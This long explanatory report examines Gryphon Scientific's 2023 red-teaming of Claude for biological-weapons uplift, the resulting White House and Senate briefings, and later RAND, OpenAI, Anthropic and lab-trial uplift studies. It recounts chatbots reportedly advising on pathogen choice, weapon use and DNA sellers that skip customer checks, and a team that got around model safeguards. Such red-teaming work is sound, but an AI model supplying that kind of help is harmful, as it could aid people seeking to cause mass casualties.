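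Anthropic said it kept the details secret because they were "highly sensitive". It offered private briefings but declined to tell Semafor anything more about the findings. In October 2023 it described some of the wider difficulties of testing for national-security risks. Such testing relies on sensitive expert knowledge, and some of it requires testers with security clearances, who may then be unable to tell the developer everything they learn. A model could also produce legally restricted information, which might get the testers or the company into legal trouble. Anthropic did not say which of these problems had come up in the biology project.

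There are good reasons to keep the questions secret. A list of the points where attackers usually get stuck would help an attacker, and a set of correct answers would help even more. Publishing the questions could also ruin the test, because they might end up in later models' training data. Even scores for each stage could show an attacker which stages to ask a model about.

These reasons do not apply to every omitted detail. Anthropic could have named the model versions, given the number of experts and questions, explained in general terms what counted as a correct answer, and published one overall score for each version. It later disclosed similar details about another test. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the company reported that groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan, that one group had only the internet, and that Deloitte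 graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

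## How did the findings reach the US government?

Casagrande briefed officials in April 2023 in a building beside the White House, and brought a box of test tubes containing synthetic DNA. Anthropic also briefed officials and presented its results to the Senate that July. By the end of October, the White House had obtained safety promises from seven AI companies and issued an executive order that covered AI and biology. There is good evidence that officials heard the warning and found it alarming, but very little evidence that it changed any particular policy.

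### The box

Casagrande brought a dozen test tubes to the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, which houses much of the White House staff, according to Bloomberg Law. The tubes contained pieces of man-made DNA that someone with the right skills could, in principle, have turned into a virus capable of causing a pandemic. He told officials there that chatbots could help terrorists choose a dangerous agent and find the materials to make it.

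Riley Griffin, the Bloomberg reporter who broke the story, first heard it from officials who had been in the room. They told her that the DNA was frightening, but that a chatbot's part in choosing it startled them more. The officials also heard that the chatbot had given advice on using a weapon and on finding DNA sellers less likely to check their customers. Casagrande himself called the box a stunt.

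Anthropic gave Casagrande free rein to brief the government, according to a passage from Bloomberg's article reproduced in *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), a post on a chemistry blog. The blog's copy of the article's opening paragraphs matches Bloomberg Law's, so the rest is probably faithful too. The passage doesn't show that Anthropic asked for the briefing or knew about the box.

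### Claude or ChatGPT?

The second account appeared in April 2026 in the New York Times article *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*. It centers on Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had warned about synthetic biology for years.

| Detail | Bloomberg, August 2024 | The New York Times, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion | Briefing beside the White House, April 2023 | White House meeting on biological risks, 2023 |
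| Chatbot | Claude suggested the pathogen and gave buying tips | ChatGPT gave instructions and named materials to buy |
| Source of the contents | Esvelt bought the DNA at Casagrande's request | Esvelt put the pieces into test tubes; no buyer named |
| Who packed the box | Casagrande | Esvelt |
| Who carried it | Casagrande | An unnamed colleague of Esvelt |

The two accounts almost certainly describe the same event. In both, Esvelt supplied unassembled parts of a pathogen, in test tubes, for a White House meeting in 2023. The unnamed colleague is presumably Casagrande.

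The disagreement about the chatbot matters most, but both versions could be true. Claude might have suggested the pathogen during Gryphon's testing, after which Esvelt asked ChatGPT how to assemble it and what to buy. Casagrande also mentioned ChatGPT to the officials, so the briefing was not only about Claude. The accounts of the packing are easier to reconcile, since Esvelt could have filled and packed the tubes and Casagrande could have put them in the black box. It is harder to say whose idea the demonstration was. Bloomberg wrote that Casagrande turned to Esvelt for help, while the Times wrote that Esvelt "helped craft" the demonstration.

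The officials could tell Griffin what Casagrande carried and said, but they hadn't seen who typed the questions or packed the tubes. Esvelt, who seems to be the Times's source, would know which chatbot he used, though he was speaking almost three years later. MIT's Media Lab reposted the passage from Dance's article under its American title, *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, so Esvelt's own institution apparently saw nothing to correct. The chat transcripts would settle who asked the questions and which chatbot answered them. Without them, Esvelt is probably the better witness on his own part, and Casagrande on how they chose the pathogen.

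If ChatGPT supplied the whole recipe, the box illustrated a danger in a competitor's product and was not a result of the Claude testing, though the rest of the briefing could still have drawn on that testing.

### What did the test tubes prove?

The demonstration showed that Esvelt could get the materials, but he was an unusually easy customer to approve. Careful DNA companies check who is buying, and Griffin gave a CDC researcher and an academic who studies Ebola as examples of buyers they would want to see. Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, fits that description. Neither account says whether he ordered in his own name, or whether any company questioned or refused an order. Without those details, the demonstration is weak evidence that a stranger with bad intentions could have bought the same DNA.

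The box also could not show any uplift, because there was no baseline. Esvelt was an expert and might have found the same materials without a chatbot.

The tubes were even further from being a weapon. Bloomberg acknowledged that their contents were not infectious without technical laboratory work. The blogger Chemjobber was scathing, writing that Casagrande might as well have brought "a raw steak or a strawberry plant". That is unfair, because DNA made to match a dangerous virus carries information specific to that virus, which a steak does not. But Chemjobber had a point about the audience, because a non-scientist looking at a dozen tubes might well think that most of the work was done.

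Specialists who have studied or handled pathogens think that someone with an AI model's answers would still have most of the work of making a biological weapon ahead of them. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared making a virus to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, told Semafor that each stage of making a weapon needs different, highly trained experts. Much of their knowledge comes from working in a laboratory, and she doubted that an AI model could replace it.

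Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, told the Times that for experienced people, the hard part is often turning a virus into a weapon rather than making it. By that reasoning, the advice about using a weapon, which Casagrande could only describe, may have mattered more than anything in the tubes, at least for a skilled attacker.

Raj Panjabi, who was working on pandemic threats at the White House in 2023, has since made a similar distinction between design and production. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) wrote that a model being able to write a protocol for a pathogen is different from a person being able to make one. He wanted the government to agree in advance on warning signs and how to respond to each. One sign is someone ordering a dangerous AI-generated DNA sequence from a supplier. The 2023 demonstration roughly resembled this, except that the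 customer was a cooperative professor and the chatbot had apparently pointed to a known virus instead of designing a new one.

### Amodei's testimony

On 25 July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic had recently briefed officials and private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting". He named neither the officials nor Gryphon, and may have been referring to the April briefing or to others. Anthropic had an interest in being taken seriously, but his claim is consistent with what the officials told Griffin.

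The Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), contains one clear sign that Anthropic's forecast reached the committee. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, who said he wanted the hearing to produce enforceable laws, had read the witnesses' written testimony before he opened the session. He said some of them expected the most severe biological dangers in two years, and that it could be sooner because of "the quantity of chips, the speed of chips, the effectiveness of algorithms". Amodei's written testimony lists the same three factors in the same order. But Blumenthal was repeating the general argument about AI progress, which did not depend on anything Gryphon had measured.

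Amodei asked the government to protect the supply of advanced chips and keep models from being stolen, to require safety tests before release, and to pay for research into better tests, preferably through the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The request for safety tests follows most directly from the biology work. He accepted that strict tests might slow AI development substantially and said this might be necessary. In his opening remarks to the subcommittee, Blumenthal had already listed independent testing among the proposals gaining support in both parties.

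### The White House commitments

Four days before the hearing, seven AI companies had made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, which included testing their models for biological risks. Anthropic, which had commissioned Gryphon's tests, wrote that it was pleased to "advocate for and join" the commitments. Its support for further testing is the best documented link between the project and a government initiative. There is no record of whether Anthropic used Gryphon's results to persuade the White House or the other companies. Anthropic had been founded on a concern with AI safety and might have supported the commitments anyway.

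Blumenthal welcomed them as a start but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". Amodei suggested that Congress require the tests for all models and set standards the models had to pass.

### Did the briefing influence the executive order?

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, about six months after the briefing. The order directed agencies to set limits on the use of AI to engineer dangerous biological materials. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris warned in a speech of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions". Buchanan, a former Biden official quoted by AlterNet, later pointed to the order's long section on biology as a sign of how alert the administration had been.

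Griffin made the strongest case for a connection. She said her reporting suggested that the initial briefings were "the beginning point of a massive undertaking by government" to rethink biological risk. She had spoken to people who were there, so her judgement deserves some weight. But she started from a tip about the box, and the officials she spoke to are the ones most likely to remember it as a turning point. Someone who wrote the order's biology section might give a different account, and none of the order's drafters has publicly credited the briefing.

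If the box influenced the order, it most likely influenced the provisions on synthetic DNA, because it showed how easily someone could buy such DNA. Those provisions led to new federal rules for DNA manufacturers in April 2024. However, the journalist Mullen reported that the rules followed years of warnings that mail-order genetic material could start a pandemic. Gryphon had also worked on earlier federal guidance for these companies, before 2015. Officials already knew about the problem, so the box could at most have made it seem more urgent and tied it to AI.

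Matheny of RAND had raised similar concerns with the Senate in March 2023, before the briefing, and OpenAI had voiced them too. Because so many warnings came within a few months, the order's timing is almost no evidence of which ones influenced it.

RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) wrote that the box "sent a powerful message" about how far AI had "collapsed the barriers" to engineering bioweapons. The claim about collapsed barriers goes well beyond what a dozen tubes of unassembled DNA could show. RAND cited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and a 2025 British defence review as signs that policymakers had taken note. Both came two years after the briefing, when there was much newer evidence about AI and biology.

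President Trump revoked the order soon after returning to office in 2025, so any effect the briefing had on it was short-lived. Former officials told the Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security by the end of Biden's term. Under Trump, at times nobody there worked on it exclusively, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Embarrassing Bioweapon Reversal Exposed*. By August 2026 the administration was trying to rebuild its defences, partly because it feared what AI could do. It has since signed an accord with AI companies, which is voluntary, like the 2023 commitments. Panjabi complained that the accord largely lets the companies decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

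### The Senate forum

Casagrande presented the findings to senators on 6 December 2023, at the eighth of nine AI Insight Forums. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, ran the forums with one other Democrat and two Republicans. They were private, and Axios (2023) reported that policymakers hoped they would help lead to legislation in 2024. The eighth forum covered long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, set aside the first hour for the risks and the second for solutions.

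The organisers had asked participants for written statements of up to five pages (Bourgon, 2023, *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*). That is why there is a public account of what Gryphon did. In his statement, Casagrande explained the testing and its limits, and argued that developers could still build in safety before models became truly useful to an attacker. He did not propose a law or mention the White House briefing.

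Co-founder Jared Kaplan represented Anthropic and also submitted a statement (Kaplan 2023, *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*). The senators could therefore question both the contractor and its client about the same work. Other speakers had quite different worries. Bourgon, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was mainly concerned that humanity would lose control of very capable AI. Janet Haven, of the research institute Data & Society, argued that the best way to deal with theoretical future risks was to address the harm AI was already doing to Americans (Data & Society 2023). Schumer told reporters afterwards that the panel had been calmer than much of the public debate (Washington Examiner, *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*).

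The forum came five weeks after the executive order, so it can't have influenced it.

### Who opened the doors?

Gryphon's government work may have helped Casagrande get into the White House. He had advised federal agencies for nearly two decades, and he testified about biosafety to a House committee in the same month as the briefing. Officials who worked on biological threats could easily have known his name, and his record would have made them more likely to listen.

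There is no direct evidence that any of Gryphon's federal clients arranged the meeting, and nobody has said that one did. Anthropic was itself in contact with the White House by July at the latest. Esvelt had been warning lawmakers about synthetic biology for years and could have made the introduction. Casagrande thanked Schumer for inviting him to the Senate forum but didn't say who had suggested him, and Anthropic is as plausible a guess as any former client.

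White House visitor records normally name the staff member a guest came to see, so Casagrande's entry for April 2023 would be a good place to start.

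## Did later experiments support the 2023 findings?

Later experiments supported the 2023 findings more strongly in planning exercises than in laboratory work. Two early studies that Gryphon worked on, one with RAND and one with OpenAI, found no statistically significant advantage for people who had a language model as well as the internet. By May 2025, people planning with Claude scored far higher than people with the internet alone. But in a laboratory trial that summer, novices with models completed a demanding sequence of tasks no more often than novices without them.

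### What the red-teaming could not show

Gryphon's red-teaming did not include an internet-only baseline for comparison. In November 2023, Semafor argued that there was not yet enough evidence that language models made bioterrorism more likely, especially compared with ordinary searching. It also pointed out that someone with a list of possible pathogens would still have to find out in a laboratory which ones could be made and would survive being spread.

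Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had deeper doubts about replacing laboratory experience, which she thought was especially important in biology because the raw material is so fragile. She complained that people imagine technology advancing in a straight line and forget the difficulties of those who have to use it. Testing her objection requires a laboratory, while researchers can test Semafor's on paper by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet.

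Other early warnings also lacked a comparison group. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described an exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to look for a dangerous virus, and within an hour the chatbots had suggested four. That result is hard to interpret without knowing what similar students would have found in an hour of searching on their own.

Casagrande acknowledged to senators in December 2023 that the red-teaming did not show that a model was a better source than a search engine "or even a library". He then described an experiment meant to test whether it was.

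### The RAND experiment

In summer 2023 RAND and Gryphon asked 15 teams of three to plan a biological attack on paper. Mouton, Lucas and Guest reported the results in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. The main comparison involved 12 teams and four invented scenarios, one of them about a doomsday cult. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. RAND did not name the models, so it is unclear whether Claude was one of them. The teams had seven weeks, with a limit of 80 hours per member.

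Gryphon supplied 18 of the 45 planners and RAND the other 27. Eight judges, two of them from Gryphon and two from RAND, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four judges scored the biology and four scored the operations, meaning the practical side of carrying out the attack. They scored each plan separately, discussed their disagreements and then gave final scores.

RAND calculated each plan's viability by multiplying its two scores and taking the square root. This penalises a plan that scores well on one measure and badly on the other. A plan that scores 3 on both gets a 3, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets about 2.2, although the ordinary average is 3 in both cases.

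| Group | Biology | Operations | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4.13 | 3.06 | 3.52 |
| Internet and LLM A | 3.63 (p = 0.68) | 3.94 (p = 0.14) | 3.64 (p = 0.87) |
| Internet and LLM B | 3.13 (p = 0.22) | 2.81 (p = 0.56) | 2.96 (p = 0.25) |
| Both model groups together | 3.38 (p = 0.37) | 3.38 (p = 0.41) | 3.30 (p = 0.64) |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference from the internet-only group at least this large if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, and every p-value in the table is well above that. On average, the teams with models did slightly worse. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

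The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Mouton and colleagues estimated that it could detect a difference of about one point, and that detecting one as small as 0.22, the gap in overall viability, would take ten times as many teams. Differences between the teams also seem to have affected the results more than access to a model did. Two extra teams with little experience of biology or language models came last and third from last, even though both could use a model.

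The best score went to another extra team, which was skilled at getting around a model's safeguards. Its lead is partly due to how its plan was scored, because only four experts scored it and they skipped the formal discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The chat logs also showed that the team owed its good biology score mainly to careful reading of published gain-of-function research, and not to the model. That fits David Relman's 2016 argument that someone could gain a good deal from combining published information.

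The models' safeguards also limited the test. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching. LLM B answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. The experiment therefore measured what the models added in 2023 with safeguards in place, which could be much less than they would have added without them.

### Why did Casagrande report a different result?

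Casagrande told the senators about the experiment before RAND had published the results. He said teams with a model planned the operational side "significantly better" than teams without one, but did not differ significantly on the scientific side. RAND announced its final results on 25 January 2024 in a newsletter titled *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* The full report found no significant difference on either side and did not mention Casagrande's account.

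Casagrande, who spoke of "a frontier LLM" in the singular, may have been describing LLM A, based on earlier scores or a more lenient test. The teams with LLM A matched or beat the internet-only teams on operations in all four scenarios. RAND compared the two groups' averages and got a p-value of 0.14. Comparing the teams within each scenario and testing only for improvement gives a p-value of about 0.05 from the same scores, which is the usual threshold for significance. A small change in the scores could then decide whether the result is significant, and the judges did change some scores after their discussion.

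Even if that guess is right, his result was weak. With two models and two kinds of score, there were four chances to find an effect. If neither model had any effect and the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one falsely significant result would be about 19 percent. Mouton and colleagues also thought LLM A's good results on operations might be luck. Casagrande called the finding preliminary because so few teams had taken part, but "significantly better" was still too strong a description of what RAND eventually published.

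RAND, by contrast, played down the risk more than its results justified. According to Walsh (2024), RAND concluded in its press release that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. In the report itself, RAND was more careful and acknowledged that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

### OpenAI's larger study

Six days after RAND's announcement, OpenAI published a study of 100 people that came closer to the large comparison Casagrande had asked for. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) lists him as a co-author. Half of the participants were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each half, OpenAI randomly assigned some people to use only the internet and others to use both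 the internet and GPT-4, its best model at the time.

Gryphon wrote the five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and the rubrics for grading them. It also trained the participants and supplied an expert who graded the answers without knowing which participants had used the model. An answer that missed an early step earned no points for later steps that depended on it, which is stricter than counting correct facts.

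| Measure (out of 10) | Average gain for experts | Average gain for students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift". None of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, two or three of them would be expected to appear significant by chance. A strict correction would therefore require each p-value to be below 0.001. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

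The correction protects against false alarms but also makes real effects harder to find. OpenAI pointed out that missing a real danger may do much more harm than raising a false alarm. I therefore read OpenAI's study as weak evidence of a small benefit, and the RAND study as no evidence for or against a benefit of that size.

The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and lost time to its refusals. The experts may have gained more because they knew what to ask, or just because their version answered their questions, so the result doesn't show that models help experts more.

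OpenAI also found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected, which strengthens the baseline objection. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested date from 2023.

### Planning with Claude in 2025

The results had changed by May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The system card, the developer's report on its tests of the models, gives scores from a two-day trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards for the trial, and Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored an average of 25 percent, and people with Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent. People with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, about two and a half times the internet-only score. Every participant's plan still contained at least one critical failure.

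Anthropic presented these results as an update to the 2023 experiment. Claude had certainly improved, but that may not explain the whole difference. RAND's teams used models that refused questions, and they had seven weeks, enough time for a determined searcher to catch up. Anthropic's own series of trials is a better guide to progress. In that series, an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, raised scores to 1.53 times the baseline on the same graders' updated rubric.

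Anthropic responded by releasing Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections that it had reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. The protections included filters that blocked a narrow class of dangerous biological information. Anthropic called the step precautionary because it had not established that Opus 4 was that dangerous but could no longer rule it out.

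Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asked whether the tests supported the decision. The planning trial alone did not support it by Anthropic's own threshold. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times. But caution was reasonable because the true uplift could easily have been above 2.8, given that each group had 8 to 10 people and each average had a margin of 13 points.

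The upper threshold made less sense, because no model could have reached it in this trial. Anthropic had said that an uplift of five times or more would create significant additional risk, but the internet-only group scored 25 percent, so even a perfect score would have been only four times that.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial measuring uplift in people. OpenAI had run one in 2023, so the comparison presumably counted only tests of newer models. Either way, few developers were running such trials.

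### What Deloitte did

Deloitte, which had bought Gryphon in 2024, did four jobs for the May 2025 system card.

| Deloitte's job | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|
| Grading the plans in the trial | 63 percent, against 25 percent with the internet only |
| Questioning the model for three days | Substantially more risk at some stages, but errors that would have stopped many attackers |
| Helping to develop two long virology tasks | Scores of 0.83 and 0.72, where below 0.50 was reassuring and above 0.80 was worrying |
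| Writing 33 questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 17, where the threshold for concern was 27 |

Former Gryphon staff probably did much of this work, but the card mentions only Deloitte staff "with extensive biosecurity experience". Deloitte developed the virology tasks in the third row with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Signature Science, which had worked with Gryphon on the Kansas laboratory and gain-of-function assessments.

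The fourth row differs from the others. Two earlier versions of Claude had each beaten the experts on 18 of the 33 questions, so by this measure Claude had stopped improving, even as it became much more helpful to people writing plans. Anthropic thought the scores were unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand. Scores on other knowledge tests changed a good deal. According to Anthropic, Claude went from below expert level to comfortably above it within a year on SecureBio's test of virology problem-solving.

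### Do models help in a laboratory?

None of these studies answered Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection, because their participants did no laboratory work. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in which some participants had Claude and others had only the internet. Everyone did surprisingly well, and the trial found no uplift, but with only eight participants and fairly basic tasks, it was very unlikely to detect any.

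Anthropic then helped sponsor a much larger trial through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned about half to use the internet alone. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without a teacher on tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

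The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The difference is far from statistically significant, and two more successes in the model group would have reversed it.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of completing the sequence. They had planned for much higher success rates. Specialists and people with strong forecasting records had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group to finish.

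Other results weakly suggest a modest benefit. In the model group, 69 percent of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the internet group (p = 0.059). Across the tasks, people with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they designed afterwards, and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but they probably didn't triple it.

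These results partly support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that watching someone do the work helps. But more than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. The models did worst on assembling DNA, where they often gave people the wrong sequences and materials. A better model could correct that information.

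In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that safety assessments overstate the need for hands-on experience. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out difficult chemical syntheses to make a bomb. The case shows that a determined amateur can learn demanding laboratory work, but it is a poor guide to working with viruses, which can lose their infectivity if handled badly.

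The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But they worked only four hours a day and could not study at home, and a serious attacker might persist for much longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case.

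### Claude's current thresholds

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. It says on its Transparency Hub that it released Claude Sonnet 5.5, a recent model, with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". As in May 2025, Anthropic is describing how it handles the model and does not claim that anyone has demonstrated the danger.

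A model reaches CB-2, the higher threshold, if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the extremely specialised experts needed to design and deploy a novel weapon. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, had not reached it. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, that conclusion depends mostly on red-teaming, in which the model failed to show expert-level ideas, strategic judgement and well-calibrated technical advice. Three years after Gryphon's first tests, Anthropic was still relying heavily for this conclusion on people questioning the model and judging its answers.

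### Was the July 2023 warning right?

Anthropic had warned that the risk could become real within two to three years, that is, between July 2025 and July 2026. How accurate that warning was depends on what counts as the risk becoming real.

The warning was right about knowledge, though the period it had predicted was a little late. Claude had already overtaken specialists on a demanding virology test before that period began. Its progress was uneven, however, as its score on Deloitte's questions stayed flat.

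Amodei's forecast was roughly right about planning. RAND could not detect an advantage from using models in 2023, but the advantage was large by May 2025, two months before the forecast period began. Amodei had also warned that models without safeguards might fill in all the missing steps, but every plan written with Opus 4's help still contained a critical failure. Casagrande's faster timetable was less accurate, because novices were still getting wrong DNA sequences from the best models in the summer of 2025.

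Other developers reached a similar view at about the predicted time. In July 2025 OpenAI said it was treating ChatGPT Agent, a model that can carry out long tasks, as highly capable in this field, according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). This is limited confirmation because OpenAI was also acting as a precaution, which a company can do even if the danger never occurs.

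The warning remains unproven for laboratory success. Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit, but their trial ended in August 2025, barely a month into the period Anthropic had named, and later models were considerably stronger. The best test of whether the gains in knowledge and planning carry over to laboratory work would be to repeat the trial with those models, more participants and more time.

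## Did Gryphon's government background shape how Claude was tested?

Gryphon's government background probably shaped the testing more through the people who did it than through the methods of the gain-of-function study. Most similarities between the study and the testing have simpler explanations. The best evidence of a direct influence comes from October 2023, about eight months after the testing began, when Gryphon said it was weighing the risks of AI models against their benefits. The first testing of Claude took nearly the opposite approach to the gain-of-function study on two important points, the baseline and the treatment of published knowledge.

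### The two projects compared

In this table, "documented" means that a record shows Gryphon applying the same distinctive idea to both kinds of work. "Resemblance" means that the projects look alike but may do so for another reason. "Contradicted" means that the first testing of Claude differed from the earlier study.

| Feature | Gain-of-function study | First testing of Claude | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
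| Division into stages | From a laboratory infection to a pandemic | From choosing a pathogen to carrying out an attack | Resemblance |
| Repeated sampling | Simulations with randomly chosen inputs | Each question asked at least ten times | Resemblance |
| Expert consultation | 86 interviewees supplied information | Specialists questioned the model and judged its answers | Resemblance |
| Comparison with a baseline | Unmodified viruses | Earlier versions of the model, but no internet-only group | Contradicted |
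| Weighing of benefits | One of the study's four parts | None reported | Documented, but only for Gryphon's wider AI work |
| Published knowledge | Adds no further risk | Matters if the model makes it easier to find or use | Contradicted |
| Disclosure | 1,001-page draft open to public comment | Questions and scores withheld | Contradicted |

The fault trees and outbreak models that took up much of the gain-of-function study were no help in testing Claude. Two of the study's four parts dealt with accidents and hostile acts at laboratories, such as the escape of infected animals or the theft of vials, which don't apply to a chatbot. Casagrande had noted in his January 2016 slides that research done entirely on computers posed "an information risk only".

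The most visible similarity is the use of stages, but the stages covered different things. Those in the gain-of-function study traced a virus from an infected worker to a local outbreak and then around the world, whether or not anyone intended harm. Gryphon's questions for Claude covered the tasks a person would carry out in an attack. *Written Statement* (Casagrande, 2023) listed topics that went as far as turning a pathogen into a weapon and choosing a target. The gain-of-function study had little need to cover those topics because a contagious virus can spread from a single infected person.

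The five tasks Gryphon wrote for OpenAI's 2024 study followed similar stages, from the initial idea to the release of a pathogen. This suggests that Gryphon, not Anthropic, supplied the stages in the Claude testing, but it doesn't show that Gryphon took them from the gain-of-function study.

The repeated sampling is an even weaker link. Gryphon ran its virus simulations many times because the analysts didn't know the correct inputs, so more runs only showed what their guesses about those inputs implied. It repeated its questions to Claude because the model's answers varied, and each answer was new evidence about how the model behaved.

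In the gain-of-function study, experts mostly supplied facts and opinions, which Gryphon's analysts checked against published research, while in the Claude testing they examined the model themselves. Like the gain-of-function interviews, Gryphon's later workshops on other kinds of misuse were meant to collect expert opinion, but Casagrande didn't report any similar check on what the participants said.

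NIH commissioned the gain-of-function study for a public debate, and in 2016 Casagrande showed a public meeting which kinds of virus modification already had published methods. Neither Gryphon nor Anthropic has released a comparable table showing the stages at which Claude was most helpful, because Anthropic was a private client and the questions themselves could have guided an attacker. Gryphon was similarly cautious in its work for OpenAI, where each task involved a different pathogen and process so that nobody could combine the answers into instructions for one weapon.

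### The "Red Lines"

The strongest documentary link is in Rush's October 2023 slides for the intelligence research agency IARPA. She defined Gryphon's "Red Lines" for language models as levels of ability at which the risk of misuse "likely outweighs their benefits to science and society". She also described Gryphon's wider work on language model misuse as weighing the models' risks against their potential benefits for biological knowledge.

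NIH had asked Gryphon for the same kind of judgement about viruses. An assessment of whether the model was dangerous could have covered only the risks, so Gryphon's decision to include the benefits looks like a habit from its government work. Gryphon had also weighed harms against benefits for the national medicine stockpile and for triage after a nuclear attack.

To see how a Red Line would work, suppose three successive models save lives by speeding up medical research but also make attacks more likely.

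| Model | Expected lives saved per year | Expected lives lost per year | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 5 | +195 |
| B | 500 | 300 | +200 |
| C | 600 | 900 | −300 |

The Red Line lies somewhere between B and C. If better filters cut C's expected harm from 900 deaths to 450, C would fall on the safe side of the line, with a net effect of +150. The right limit therefore depends on both the safeguards and the model's ability, although Rush described the Red Lines as thresholds of ability.

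The example also assumes that someone can measure the benefits and harms in the same unit. Gryphon couldn't do that in the gain-of-function study, and language models had a much shorter track record. Rush gave no numbers for the Red Lines and didn't explain how Gryphon would calculate them.

Red Lines also resemble Casagrande's 2016 proposal for a maximum tolerable risk at each level of laboratory containment. Both involve setting a limit in advance and judging individual cases against it. The 2016 limit would have applied only to risk, while a Red Line would also consider benefits.

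The Red Lines' connection to Claude is less clear. Rush listed the clients as leading model developers, the US government and the government of another G7 country, without naming any company. Anthropic was very probably one of the developers, but neither Casagrande nor Anthropic reported weighing Claude's benefits in the first round of testing. There is also no sign that Anthropic adopted the Red Lines. Its CB-2 threshold, for example, depends on what a well-resourced team could do with a model, regardless of the model's benefits to science.

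The idea of thresholds could also have come from Anthropic, whose co-founders had discussed a series of danger thresholds in late 2022, before Gryphon started work. Gryphon may have borrowed the idea and added the weighing of benefits itself.

By October 2023, governments were paying Gryphon to study the misuse of AI, so its government work and its AI work had begun to overlap.

### The missing comparison

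The strongest evidence against a direct influence is that the first testing of Claude had no internet-only baseline. Comparison was central to the gain-of-function study, and Casagrande's slides capitalized "CHANGE" to stress that the analysts were measuring how much modified viruses changed the risk. If Gryphon had simply reused that method, it would have started by asking what Claude added to a search engine.

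That approach would have suited the new subject well. If people answer 30 percent of the questions correctly with the internet alone and 36 percent with both the internet and Claude, Claude has made them 1.2 times as successful. If a harsh grader halves both scores, the ratio is still 1.2, just as a shared error in accident rates cancels out when analysts compare two viruses. A ratio would have removed some of the doubt about how Gryphon marked the answers.

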